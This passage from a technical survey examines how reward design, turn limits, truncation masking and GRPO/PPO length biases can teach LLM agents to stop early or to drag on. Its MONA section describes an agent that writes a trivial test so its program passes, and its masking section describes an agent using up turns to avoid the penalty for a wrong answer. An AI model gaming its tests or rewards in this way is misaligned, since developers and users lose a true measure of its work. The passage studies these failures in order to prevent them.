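Ye and colleagues tested OTC's training method, OTC-PO, in more detail. They built their own version and trained models of three sizes with it, to compare it with their method, CARE-PO. A CARE-PO model has two modes, which the user selects with a low or high effort tag in the prompt. The table gives the success rate on GAIA's 165 validation questions and the average number of calls per question.

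| Model size (parameters) | Before training | OTC-PO | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5%, 8.27 calls | 28.1%, 4.14 calls | 31.9%, 5.01 calls | 31.9%, 7.60 calls |
| 9 billion | 40.2%, 8.26 calls | 40.6%, 5.01 calls | 39.8%, 3.42 calls | 43.8%, 4.44 calls |
| 27 billion | 51.3%, 10.66 calls | 52.1%, 5.57 calls | 57.4%, 5.20 calls | 54.7%, 6.12 calls |

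In this table, OTC-PO makes 39% to 50% fewer tool calls with no loss of accuracy, but the figures for the largest model come from a version saved partway through training. After step 300 of the 500-step run, that model's calls fell to 0.01 per trajectory. In a longer run of 1,000 steps, it again ended up making no calls, and its success rate in training also fell.

OTC-PO compares each correct attempt with the correct attempt in its group that used the fewest tool calls, so the standard changes as the agent's behavior does. If one attempt happens to answer correctly from memory, the standard for that group becomes zero calls, and correct attempts that searched earn less. Such groups become more common as the agent searches less. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, the penalty for calls no longer distinguishes between them, and the group contains no successful search for training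 to reinforce.

The two smaller models did not collapse, but that doesn't prove that size causes the problem. Ye and colleagues trained the largest model at a higher learning rate, so each update changed it more. The evidence also comes from one implementation, built by researchers with a competing method, CARE-PO. However, they trained CARE-PO with the same learning rate and number of steps, and it did not collapse at any size.

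Even without a collapse, OTC-PO's smallest model seems to have learned to stop early. On four sets of questions that require combining several facts, its success rate fell from 66.0% to 52.0%, from 45.2% to 30.6%, from 21.4% to 15.6% and from 47.2% to 33.6%. On HotpotQA, the second of these sets, its average number of calls fell from 2.89 to 0.77. These questions need few searches, so a model that generally searches less soon skips necessary ones. On GAIA, the same model halved its calls without losing accuracy, so someone who looked only at that test might have concluded that it had cut only unnecessary calls.

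### The repair in CARE-PO

CARE-PO measures calls against a budget that stays fixed during training. For each of 300 training tasks, Ye and colleagues had a language model reduce a recorded successful attempt to a minimal chain of necessary steps. The number of steps, from 3 to 5, became the task's reference budget $B$. The language model also listed two or three pieces of evidence that the agent had to find with its tools.

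The cost of an attempt is

$$u = \frac{\text{calls} + \text{repeated calls}}{B} + (1 - E),$$

where $E$ is the share of the listed evidence that the agent found. An exact repeat of an earlier call counts twice, and missing evidence counts as if the agent had spent more of its budget. The reward is

$$R = V\,\bigl[1 + 0.5\tanh\bigl(g(1-u)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $V$ is 1 for a correct answer and a fraction of $E$ for a wrong one. The function $\tanh$ rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5. $g$ sets how steeply the reward falls with cost. It is larger under the low effort tag, so each extra call near the budget lowers the reward more.

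For a task with a budget of 4 calls and $g$ set to 1, a correct answer that uses exactly 4 calls and finds all the evidence earns 1.00. With 8 different calls it earns 0.62, and with 2 calls it earns 1.23. A wrong answer without any calls earns zero. Wrong answers earn at most 0.45 and correct ones at least 0.50, so an agent cannot make up for a wrong answer by saving calls. But a correct guess without any calls also earns 1.00, which is more than a careful search earns if it goes over budget. The rule can therefore still reward guessing on questions that the model often gets right from memory.

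CARE-PO also adds the recorded successful attempt to every group of new attempts. The recorded attempt's advantage cannot fall below zero, so training never makes it less likely. When most of the new attempts fail, its advantage is positive, so training makes its actions more likely. The recorded attempt also raises the group's average, so failed attempts that make no calls get a negative advantage.

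Over the last fifth of training, the smallest model made no calls in only 2.22% of attempts, the middle model in 1.42%, and the largest in 0.28%. In the 1,000-step run, the largest model levelled off at about three calls per attempt and its success rate did not decline.

Much of the saving came from cutting wasted calls. For the 9-billion-parameter model in its low-effort mode, the share of GAIA attempts that hit the 20-call limit fell from 15.6% to 1.4%, and almost all of these attempts had failed. On 37 questions that the model answered correctly in every run both before and after training, calls fell by 57.5%. However, the language model used to classify the calls labelled 21% of the removed ones as necessary.

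The loss of necessary calls may explain why the same model's success rate fell on all four sets of shorter questions, in both low-effort and high-effort modes. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the rate fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and to 70.4% at high effort, compared with 70.6% under OTC-PO. A reward can therefore prevent a collapse and still teach an agent to stop too soon.

CARE-PO also requires more preparation than a simple penalty per call. Each training task needs a recorded successful attempt, an answer that a program can check, and a language model to set the budget and look for the evidence. Ye and colleagues tested it only on question answering, with one family of models.

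It is also unclear which part of CARE-PO prevents the collapse. Removing the penalty for missing evidence for the 9-billion-parameter model raised calls from 3.42 to 4.00 per question and barely changed the success rate. But OTC-PO had not collapsed at that size either, so the comparison cannot show whether the penalty prevents collapse in the largest model.

### Which attempts should pay for their length

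A rule can penalize turns only in correct attempts. Under such a rule, submitting the date-bug patch at turn 5 has an expected reward of $0.10(1-5k)$, and continuing to turn 20 has an expected reward of $0.40(1-20k)$. Continuing is better as long as the penalty per turn, $k$, is below 0.04, which is twice the limit when every attempt is penalized. On an impossible task, this rule gives the agent no reason to finish sooner. OTC also exempts failed attempts, but its collapse shows that this is not enough when the standard for correct attempts keeps tightening.

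Applying the length penalty only to failed attempts gives the same break-even penalty of 0.04 in this example, but it encourages the agent to finish sooner on different tasks. An agent can reduce its loss on an impossible task by submitting sooner. It also has a reason to submit quickly on difficult tasks, where it fails most of the time.

Tai and colleagues also penalize failures, but for particular behaviours instead of for every turn. Their research agent searches the web and inspects images, and a language model scores its answers from 0 to 1. The rule subtracts 0.10 if an unsuccessful attempt used fewer than three tools, which penalizes giving up almost at once. It also subtracts 0.10 from unsuccessful attempts that use up a turn's token allowance without acting or answering, and 0.10 from those that keep repeating stock phrases. It subtracts 0.10 for repeated searches even when the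 answer is correct, and adds 0.10 to a correct answer if the system did not have to instruct the agent to use a tool.

Under this rule, a correct answer after one search is not penalized. An agent that has found nothing after two searches has a reason to try a third, although it can also avoid the penalty by making a pointless third search. Another weakness is that the reward cannot fall below zero, so a completely wrong answer scores zero whether the agent used one tool or thirty. The penalty for quitting therefore affects only answers that earned partial credit.

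The agent's average number of tool calls rose from 14.3 in the first five training steps to 21.7 in the last five. But Tai and colleagues raised the limit from 25 turns to 75 over the same period, so the increase is not evidence that the penalties worked. Incorrect attempts also used more calls than correct ones at every step, so a penalty on each call would have reduced rewards most on the difficult questions.

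### When every step has the same sign

A reward can favour early endings even if it includes no explicit penalty for length. This problem is well known in imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. In adversarial imitation learning, a second model, the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. It gives each action a probability $D$ of being the expert's, and the agent gets more reward for actions with a higher $D$.

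The formula that converts $D$ into a reward can influence when the agent ends an episode, whatever the discriminator has learned. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal et al., 2018) compares two common formulas. The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so the agent can limit its losses by ending the episode, after which the reward is zero. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so the agent gains by staying in the episode, even if it only moves in circles.

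Their example of the positive formula has two states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal, while a looping agent returns to the first state once before finishing. With base-10 logarithms, the expert's two moves earn about 0.30 and 0.48, and the step back earns roughly zero because the expert never takes it. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the expert's path is worth 0.77 and the looping path 1.06, so an agent that maximizes this reward will loop.

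A reward that can be either positive or negative can still be biased early in training. The reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$ is negative whenever $D$ is below one half. An untrained agent's actions are easy to distinguish from the expert's, so most of its early rewards are negative. Kostrikov and colleagues report that agents in this situation commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

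Their correction is to learn a reward for what happens after the episode ends. They treat the end as a state that the agent enters and never leaves, and each step there earns a learned reward $e$. If the agent's last action earns $r$, the total from that action onwards is

$$r + \gamma e + \gamma^2 e + \gamma^3 e + \cdots = r + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,e.$$ If an ordinary step costs 0.3 and each step in the end state also costs 0.3, the agent saves nothing by leaving early. The discriminator learns the value of the end state from the expert's episodes and the agent's, so ending can become either attractive or unattractive.

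However, this correction uses the same end state for every ending. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) points out that a task can have several endings, only some of which complete it. For example, the coding agent's submit command ends the attempt the same way after a full repair as after a careless patch. The paper also found that a version of the correction that learned only from the agent's current behaviour needed more experience than the uncorrected method.

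Even after the bias is removed, the condition that ends an episode still reveals information about the task. The documentation of imitation, a software library for this kind of learning, gives two standard test problems as examples. In MountainCar an episode ends when the car reaches the top of the hill, so shorter episodes are better, while in CartPole it ends when the pole falls, so longer ones are better. A learner can solve either problem by learning only whether its rewards should be positive or negative. The documentation therefore recommends testing such methods on episodes of fixed length, which is hard to do with an agent whose job includes deciding when its work is finished.

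### Graders that unfinished work can pass

A grader can also remove the benefit of continuing by not testing the extra work. If the hidden tests for the date bug check only for the crash, the quick patch and the full repair both receive a reward of 1. A plain outcome reward favors neither, but any penalty per turn or discounting of later rewards favors the quick patch. Coding agents that stop once an easy check passes face the same incentive.

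The problem is worse when the agent can influence how hard the check is. *MONA* (2025) studies an agent that writes the tests for a program before writing the program. If the reward depends on passing those tests, the agent can write a trivial test and then a program that passes it. The grader detects no failure at either step, because the test exists and the program passes it. The paper treats this as multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flawed reward through a plan that spans several actions.

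MONA rewards each step for its immediate result and for an overseer's opinion of whether it is a good step towards the goal. It does not reward the first step for what happens in the second, so the agent gets no extra reward for a trivial test that makes the program easier to write. The overseer might still approve of such a test, so the remedy depends on an overseer who can recognize a test that checks too little.

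## Cut-offs and discarded trajectories that make long attempts look like failures

A limit on turns can make short attempts look better than long ones even when the reward rule treats every correct result alike. Statisticians call an observation censored when measurement stops before the outcome is known, as when a medical trial ends while some patients are still in treatment. A trajectory cut off at turn 20 is censored in this sense, because we know that the agent had not finished by then but not whether it would have succeeded at turn 25. Scoring such a trajectory as zero records an unknown result as a failure.

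### A quick guess, a 25-turn repair and a 20-turn limit

Suppose the coding agent can either make a quick guess at turn 5, which passes the tests 10% of the time, or do a full repair, which takes 25 turns and passes 40% of the time. If training cuts attempts off at 20 turns and scores truncated ones as zero, a full repair can never earn a reward, so guessing is the best policy. If users later allow 25 turns, an agent that still guesses will succeed 10% of the time instead of 40%.

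In a GRPO group of 20 attempts, an agent might guess ten times and start the full repair ten times. If one guess passes and the limit cuts off all ten repairs, the group's average reward is 0.05, and the average advantage is +0.23 for guesses and −0.23 for repairs. If four of the repairs would have passed without the limit, removing it would reverse the signs, giving −0.35 for guesses and +0.35 for repairs.

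In the observed data, short attempts succeed 10 percentage points more often than long ones, but the causal gap, measured with 25 turns available, is 30 points in favour of long attempts. Collecting more data under the same limit would not correct the error, because no attempt reaches turn 25.

### Limits that belong to the task and limits that exist only in training

If users impose the same 20-turn limit, guessing is the right policy. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, which uses simulated robots and small grid worlds, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues distinguish tasks that naturally last for a fixed period from tasks that could continue indefinitely and are interrupted during training only to give the agent more varied experience.

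The agents in these experiments learn value functions by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the training target for the value of $s$ is

$$r + \gamma\,\hat v(s'),$$

where $\hat v(s')$ is the current estimate of the value of the next state. When an episode ends, nothing follows, so the target is $r$ alone.

If the agent cannot see how much time is left, the same state is sometimes followed by further rewards and sometimes by the end of the episode. The value function learns a rough average of the two. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can wait without penalty or jump for a reward of 1, but after the jump it loses 1 at every further step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that cannot see the time left can do no better than never jumping.

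When a task really has a time limit, Pardo and colleagues propose including the remaining time in what the agent observes. They tested this on a driving task where a car waits in a queue nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue advances the car half the time. Overtaking advances it 80% of the time but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the episode. Agents that could see the remaining time used both it and the distance left to decide when to overtake, while agents without this information used only their position.

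If a time limit exists only in training, the remedy is to keep bootstrapping at the cut-off. The target remains $r + \gamma\,\hat v(s')$, where $\hat v(s')$ estimates the rewards that would have followed the cut-off. The treatments lead to different behaviour in a grid world with a goal worth 50 in one corner, a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner, a penalty of 1 per move, and episodes of three steps. The standard agent heads for the closest goal even when it can't arrive in time. The agent that observes the time heads for the closest goal only when it can arrive, and otherwise stays put to avoid the movement penalty. The agent that bootstraps past the limit always heads for the goal worth 50.

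The same contrast appears with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward. When it could observe the time remaining in a 300-step episode, it learned to throw itself forward at the end to gain distance. Pardo and colleagues note that it would fall if the episode continued. To produce a robot that keeps hopping, they trained it in 200-step episodes, bootstrapped past the limit, and then tested it for up to a million steps. Of 40 training runs, 7 produced a robot that lasted the full million steps, while the best run without this bootstrapping lasted 7,238.

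How to score the coding agent's unfinished work depends on whether users impose the 20-turn limit. If they do, the system should show the agent how many turns remain and score unfinished work as a failure. If the limit only saves computing time, the value of a half-finished repair should reflect its 40% chance of passing. A language model can also count the turns in its history, so under a fixed limit it could learn to submit just before turn 20.

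Bootstrapping is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a hopping robot. Plain GRPO has no value function, and PPO's must be accurate at the cut-off. The robot's value function can learn about later steps from earlier ones, because a hop at step 250 is much like a hop at step 150. But the value of a half-finished repair at turn 20 depends on turns 21 to 25, which no training attempt reaches. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable estimates and recommend starting episodes from varied states. For the coding agent, this could mean starting some attempts from a state saved at turn 15 of an earlier attempt, which would leave enough turns to finish the repair.

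### Masking truncated trajectories

Another approach, called masking, leaves truncated attempts out of the update. *DAPO* tested a method called overlong filtering, which sets the training loss of truncated responses to zero. The paper argues that penalizing these responses can punish sound reasoning merely for its length, and reports that filtering made training more stable and improved results. The documentation of rLLM's *DeepSWE*, which trains a software-repair agent with GRPO, describes a similar method called compact filtering. It masks trajectories that exceed the length limit or run out of time.

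The effect of masking depends on whether the truncated attempts still count towards the group's average reward. The table shows this for the group of ten guesses and ten repairs.

| Treatment of the ten repairs | Average advantage of guesses | Average advantage of repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | −0.35 | +0.35 |
| Cut off at turn 20 and scored as zero | +0.23 | −0.23 |
| Masked, but still counted in the average | +0.23 | no update |
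| Masked and left out of the average | 0 | no update |

If the repairs still count in the average, they lower it to 0.05, so guessing looks better than it should and becomes more likely. Leaving them out removes this error. However, the agent still gets no evidence that a repair would have succeeded 40% of the time, so training doesn't change how often it guesses or attempts a repair.

Masking also removes the penalty from attempts that would never have succeeded. An agent that repeats the same failed command until turn 20 receives no penalty, while a failed guess in the last row has an advantage of −0.33. An agent can therefore learn to use up its turns to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer.

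Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) explain in *EasyPPO* how this can happen under PPO. If neither the policy nor the value function learns from truncated attempts, the value function predicts the average reward of completed attempts. In the idealized case where this prediction is exact, training maximizes $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[R]$, where $R$ is the reward and $C$ means that the attempt finished before the limit.

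Suppose the coding agent submits a guess in each of 100 attempts, and 10 pass. It then learns to submit only the 20 patches that look best and lets the other 80 attempts run into the limit. Of the 20 it submits, 6 pass. The success rate among completed attempts rises from 10% to 30%, but the overall rate falls from 10% to 6%.

Zhou and colleagues observed a similar pattern when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When they masked truncated attempts for both the policy and the value function, the reward of completed attempts rose, but the share of truncated attempts approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Masking truncated attempts for the policy alone gave the highest overall reward, although truncation rose sharply and the reward dropped near step 160.

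This last arrangement works better because the value function still learns that truncated attempts tend to earn less. Following the paper's analysis, the idealized policy update becomes

$$P(C)\,\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \bigl(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\bigr)\nabla P(C).$$

The $\nabla P(C)$ term makes finishing more likely whenever completed attempts earn more on average than truncated ones. This discourages endless attempts, but it also favours the guess over the repair in the 20-turn example, because only the guess can finish. The same effect gives guesses an advantage of +0.23 in the third row of the table. A rule based only on whether an attempt reached the limit cannot discourage endless loops without also discouraging slow repairs.

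*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which trains coding models, never masks truncated responses that were marked incorrect or whose last 128 tokens repeat the previous 128, and it masks only a share of the rest. Masking a larger share made responses grow faster towards the limit and lowered the best performance the model reached. Masking 30% of these responses made responses grow almost as much as masking all of them.

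### When masking helps

Masking seems to be most useful when the limit is tight. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained a model on mathematics problems under successively higher limits, found that masking helped at about 8,000 tokens, but that training without it gave better results at 32,000. The model trained without masking also wrote shorter responses, and it still performed better when allowed 64,000 tokens in testing, especially on coding problems. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) likewise reports clear benefits at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, masking made responses longer, and the responses it removed were mostly unproductive.

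A likely explanation is that a tight limit cuts off many responses that would have been correct, so a score of zero is often wrong. Under a generous limit, a larger share of the truncated responses are repetitive or off track, so a score of zero is more often right.

However, *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) defends penalizing truncated responses. It reports that negative advantages for these responses made the model use fewer tokens without reducing its ability to improve in later stages with higher limits. During the first 100 training steps, overall accuracy rose while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. The decline could mean that the model had started to rush, or that it had begun to finish responses to harder questions, which the limit had previously cut off. Including those responses would lower the average even if no answer got worse.

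These comparisons show that penalizing truncation need not harm a model if later training allows long enough responses. But they all used models that write a single response, so they are weaker evidence about agents.

### Attempts cancelled because others finished first

A training system can also discard long attempts even when they exceed no limit. Because a few slow attempts can hold up a whole batch, some systems start more attempts than they need and stop once enough have finished. Whether an attempt is kept then depends on how long the others in the batch take.

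*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a 122-billion-parameter agent that works in a Linux terminal. The system launches 560 attempts, each at a different task, keeps the first 512 to finish and cancels the rest. In one measured step, it cancelled 48 of 561 attempts (8.6%). The count of completed attempts did not show this loss because the batch was full.

In the worst case, this rule could remove all evidence for persistence. Suppose 68 of the 560 attempts are at tasks like the one with the 25-turn repair, and the agent guesses in 20 of them and starts the full repair in the other 48. If those 48 are the slowest attempts in the batch, the system cancels them all, including about 19 that would have succeeded. Training then uses only the 20 guesses, of which about two pass. The cancelled attempts receive no penalty, but the agent cannot learn that full repairs succeed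 more often than guesses.

According to Yang and colleagues, the cancelled attempts are concentrated in the hardest families of tasks. Shuffling the tasks before launch does not help, because attempts are cancelled after launch. Their reward gives credit for each test that the agent's work passes, which was meant to help the agent learn from tasks it could only partly solve, but a cancelled attempt never reaches the tests. They call the bias against the longest attempts mild in one place, but list the loss of the hardest attempts among their limitations. They also note that the agent's remaining failures are concentrated on the same kinds of tasks, which often take hundreds of turns and time out.

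Still, the agent did not learn to stop early in general. Its average number of turns in training roughly doubled, from 10.4 to about 21, and its success rate on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 test rose from 49.4% to 64.0%. The reward for each additional passed test may have encouraged longer attempts and hidden any effect of the cancellations. Success on medium tasks rose from 58% to 78%, but on hard tasks only from 30% to 33%. Losing many hard attempts from training could explain this difference, but hard tasks could also have improved less simply because they are hard. Separating these explanations would require a run without cancellations.

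Applying the same rule within GRPO groups would bias training more directly, because it would remove long attempts from the comparison that determines which behaviour to reinforce. Waiting for every attempt to finish avoids this problem but leaves computers idle, which is one reason Yang and colleagues prefer PPO.

The system could also pause unfinished attempts and resume them in the next round, a method called partial-rollout continuation. A 25-turn repair could then finish one round late and still count. But the policy changes between rounds, so the early and late turns of a resumed attempt would come from different versions of the agent. T1 already trains asynchronously, collecting new attempts while it updates the policy on the previous batch, so its data is one update old. Yang and colleagues cite experiments on a mathematics model in which standard GRPO collapsed when the data was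 eight updates old. They are working on continuation, but say they have yet to establish its benefit for final performance.

### Ending unpromising attempts on purpose

Some training systems try to predict which attempts will fail and end them early. Because the system makes this decision rather than the agent, training does not directly reinforce stopping. The main questions are how accurate the predictions are and what reward an interrupted attempt receives.

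*The Courage to Stop* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) introduces LEAST, a method for simulated robots and mazes. At each step, LEAST compares the estimated value of the agent's action with the median value at the same step in recent episodes. If the estimate is too low, it ends the episode and starts a new one. The threshold is more lenient when the value function still has much to learn from a situation, so that the agent can explore unfamiliar routes.

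LEAST helped three standard algorithms learn faster and perform better by the end of training on four simulated movement tasks. On one task with camera images, training converged about 30% faster. But scores could vary more between runs, and the method depended on having enough past episodes for comparison. On a task with a four-legged robot, the average score was 6,836 when the method started with 250 reference episodes and 4,718 when it started with 50.

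These results do not show that ending an attempt early is harmless when the only reward comes at the end. The robots receive rewards throughout an episode, and the algorithms learn from individual steps using an estimate of later rewards, so an interrupted episode does not have to count as a failure. When a coding agent receives only a final score, its designers have to choose what reward, if any, to give an unfinished attempt.

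*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses a predicted chance of success as that score. Its model, Precog-RM, converts an agent's actions and the environment's responses into numerical representations, then compares an unfinished attempt with successful and failed attempts at the same task. If the predicted chance of success rises above a threshold such as 0.8, the system ends the attempt and gives it the reward for success. If the chance falls below 0.2, the attempt gets the reward for failure.

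On unseen customer-service tasks, a threshold of 0.9 ended 45% of attempts early, and 84% of the predictions for those attempts were correct. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 roughly doubled the number of steps saved but reduced accuracy to 74%, so about one in four of the interrupted attempts would have received the wrong reward.

Gill and colleagues used the controller while training an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on retail customer-service tasks. The reference attempts came either from the current run or from a set collected in advance with a larger model. The table gives the pass rate for each setting, averaged over three training runs. The model's pass rate before training was 20.8%.

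| Reference attempts | Threshold | Attempts per group of 16 that had to finish | Compute saved | Pass rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | none | 16 | 0% | 35.0% |
| Current run | 0.8 | 4 | 10.1% | 35.6% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 4 | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| Current run | 0.7 | 0 | 35.5% | 32.8% |
| Current run | 0.65 | 0 | 43.0% | 30.8% |
| Collected in advance | 0.8 | 0 | 47.3% | 31.9% |
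| Collected in advance | 0.7 | 0 | 63.0% | 28.3% |

Only the most cautious setting matched standard GRPO. Gill and colleagues call the setting that saved 47.3% of compute comparable to this baseline because its pass rate was within one standard deviation. With three runs per setting and a baseline standard deviation of 3.6 points, a difference of about three points could be due to chance. But five of the six settings had lower averages than the baseline, and the setting that saved the most compute kept only 53% of the improvement from training.

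Gill and colleagues also argue that the predicted rewards did not bias training, because the average training reward was similar across settings. This is weak evidence, since the predictions supplied part of that reward. The pass rate on the test tasks is more informative, and it generally fell as the system ended more attempts.

Wrong predictions could also teach an agent to avoid slow approaches. Suppose the coding agent's full repair looks unpromising at turn 10 because it has not yet changed any code, while the successful reference attempts are all lucky guesses. The system would end the repair and score it as a failure, much as a 20-turn limit would. Letting some attempts finish gives training a few true results that can help offset these errors. In the experiment, however, requiring 4 of 16 attempts to finish made no clear difference at a threshold of 0.7. The pass rate was 32.2% with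 the requirement and 32.8% without it.

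## How a training update turns a correlation into a habit

A spurious correlation between short attempts and correct answers need not teach an agent to stop early, because an exact gradient of expected reward, computed on the agent's own attempts, credits an action only with its effect on the reward. In practice, training does not follow this exact gradient. It may imitate old data, weight attempts by their length, or estimate an action's effect from a handful of attempts, and each of these can turn the correlation into a habit of stopping early.

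### What an exact gradient credits

Suppose that at some history the coding agent submits with probability $p$ and continues with probability $1-p$. Submitting passes the tests with probability $S$, and continuing under the current policy passes them with probability $C$. The chance of success from this history is

$$J = pS + (1-p)C.$$

The policy controls $p$ through a parameter $z$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a higher $z$ makes submitting more likely. The derivative is

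$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(S-C).$$

An exact update therefore makes submitting more likely only if $S$ is greater than $C$. The calculation does not use the success rate of short attempts at other tasks or from other histories.

$S$ and $C$ are unknown during training, so the training system estimates the gradient from sampled attempts. Each attempt contributes its reward multiplied by the derivative of the log-probability of the chosen action, which is $1-p$ for submitting and $-p$ for continuing. The average contribution is $p(1-p)S - (1-p)pC$, which equals the exact gradient. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from every reward adds $-b\,[p(1-p) - (1-p)p] = 0$ to this average. A baseline that does not depend on the chosen action can therefore reduce noise without changing the average.

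These weights also remove the effect of task difficulty. In the earlier example of 200 attempts, the agent made short attempts at 80% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones. Suppose the agent chooses the length at the start, and one parameter raises the odds of a short attempt on both kinds of task. On easy tasks, a short success contributes $1-0.8 = 0.2$ and a long one $-0.8$. On hard tasks, the contributions are $0.8$ and $-0.2$. Failures contribute nothing because their reward is zero. The total is

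$$72(0.2) - 19(0.8) + 2(0.8) - 32(0.2) = -5.6.$$

The total is negative, so the update makes short attempts less likely, despite their 23-point lead in the pooled data.

The same reasoning applies to early mistakes, because the history includes them. In the misread error message example, submitting at turn 8 would have failed every time, so following the exact gradient at those histories makes continuing more likely.

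This result concerns the average reward on the training tasks. If a penalty or a turn limit makes quick guesses earn more reward than full repairs, an exact gradient will favour quick guesses. The result also doesn't determine how the agent will behave on other kinds of task.

### Copying successful attempts

Another way to train an agent is to collect successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. Half of the 200 attempts are short, but short attempts account for 74 of the 125 successes (59%). A student model that cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones would learn to make short attempts 59% of the time on both. Its success rate would be 57.1%, compared with 62.5% for the agent it copied.

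This result depends on the student being unable to tell easy tasks from hard ones. Short trajectories make up 79% of the successes on easy tasks and 6% of those on hard tasks. Both shares are lower than the original agent's 80% and 20%, so a student that could recognize difficulty would learn to stop early less often than the original agent on both kinds of task. A language model can read the task, but it may not recognize from the text how hard it is.

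The gradient has the opposite sign for the blind student because its probabilities are different. If the student starts by making short attempts half the time, each short success contributes $+0.5$ and each long one $-0.5$. The total is $74(0.5) - 51(0.5) = +11.5$, whereas the same attempts and rewards give $-5.6$ for the agent that produced the data. That agent chose length based on difficulty, which the student cannot see, so the student's weights do not correct for it.

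Training the student on its own fresh successes would start to reverse the mistake. The student now makes short attempts at 59% of tasks, whether easy or hard, so difficulty no longer influences length. Its short attempts succeed 50% of the time and its long ones 67.5%, so short attempts would make up only 52% of its successes. A student trained on those successes would succeed 58.4% of the time, and another round would lower the share of short attempts to 44%. If the student instead kept training on the original successes, the share would stay at 59% however long training lasted. Attempts from another model, or a store of the agent's own old successes, can therefore preserve a spurious link that fresh attempts would remove.

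Old data can be corrected if the original agent's probability of choosing each action is known. Each contribution is multiplied by the ratio of the student's probability for that action to the original agent's. A short success on an easy task then counts $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$ times, and a long one $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$ times. These weights change the student's total from $+11.5$ to $-8.75$, and the negative total favours longer attempts. PPO uses the same kind of ratio when it reuses a batch, but clipping limits the correction. Someone who copies successes from another model may have no record of that model's probabilities.

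### Dividing each attempt by its own length

Standard GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then over the group. If every turn has the same number of tokens, an action in a 20-turn attempt gets a quarter of the weight of an action in a 5-turn attempt with the same advantage.

This breaks the guarantee about baselines. With $T_S$ as the length of the attempt if the agent submits now and $T_C$ as its length if the agent continues, the update favours submitting when

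$$\frac{S-b}{T_S} > \frac{C-b}{T_C}.$$

The baseline no longer cancels, because the agent's choice affects the length by which GRPO divides it.

Dividing by length can teach an agent to stop too soon when an attempt is going well and to carry on too long when it is going badly. Suppose the group's average reward is 0.5, and each choice is scored by its expected reward minus that average, divided by the number of turns. In an attempt that is going well at turn 8, submitting would pass 80% of the time, and working until turn 20 would raise this to 90%. Submitting scores $0.3/8 = 0.0375$ and continuing scores $0.4/20 = 0.02$, so the update favours submitting even though continuing would succeed more often. In an attempt that is going badly, submitting at turn 8 might pass 20% of the time, and working until turn 20 might reduce this to 10%. The scores are then $-0.0375$ and $-0.02$, so the update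 favours continuing even though submitting would succeed more often.

Liu et al. (2025), a different group from the one that developed LEAST, argued that dividing by response length encourages longer responses when the advantage is negative and shorter ones when it is positive, and proposed removing the division. Fatemi and colleagues object that a longer response also adds more terms to the sum, so the numerator grows along with the denominator. This is true of the response as a whole, but the weight on any single decision still shrinks as the response gets longer. Fatemi and colleagues' own theorem about two correct responses with equal advantages contains the ratio of the two lengths, and under similar conditions the shorter response gets the stronger reinforcement.

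Fatemi and colleagues also prove that a negative advantage lowers the probability of the token that ended the response, and call this enough to encourage longer responses. But the same update also makes the earlier decisions to continue less likely. For an agent that submits with probability $p$ at every turn, an attempt of $T$ turns with advantage $\hat A$ changes the parameter $z$ in proportion to

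$$\hat A\,(1-pT).$$

Dividing by length alters the size of this change but not its sign. With $p$ at 5%, a failed 5-turn attempt makes submitting less likely, while a failed 40-turn attempt makes it more likely. A failed attempt that is long enough can therefore shorten later attempts.

GRPO can also shorten responses when every response gets the same reward. Fatemi and colleagues found that, on problems a model never solved, the loss and the reward stayed at zero while the length of the shortest responses collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the term that penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model. A correlation between length and correctness could not have caused it, because there were no correct answers.

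### How PPO's credit fades with distance

PPO has a different length bias when a setting called $\lambda$ is below 1. PPO calculates advantages from changes in the value function's prediction $V$. At each step, the change is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at that step. The advantage of an action is the sum of the changes that follow it, with each later change shrunk by another factor of $\lambda$:

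$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots.$$

Suppose the predictions stay almost flat until the end of a response of $T$ tokens. Only the last change then matters. Call it $R$, the final reward minus the last prediction. The final token gets an advantage of $R$, the one before it $\lambda R$, and so on back to the start. For a long response, these sum to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, so the average advantage per token is roughly

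$$\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}.$$

The loss is the negative of this average. With the common setting of $\lambda = 0.95$ and an $R$ of $-0.5$, the loss is 0.01 for a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.005 for one of 2,000. For a correct answer with a positive $R$, a shorter response has a lower loss. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

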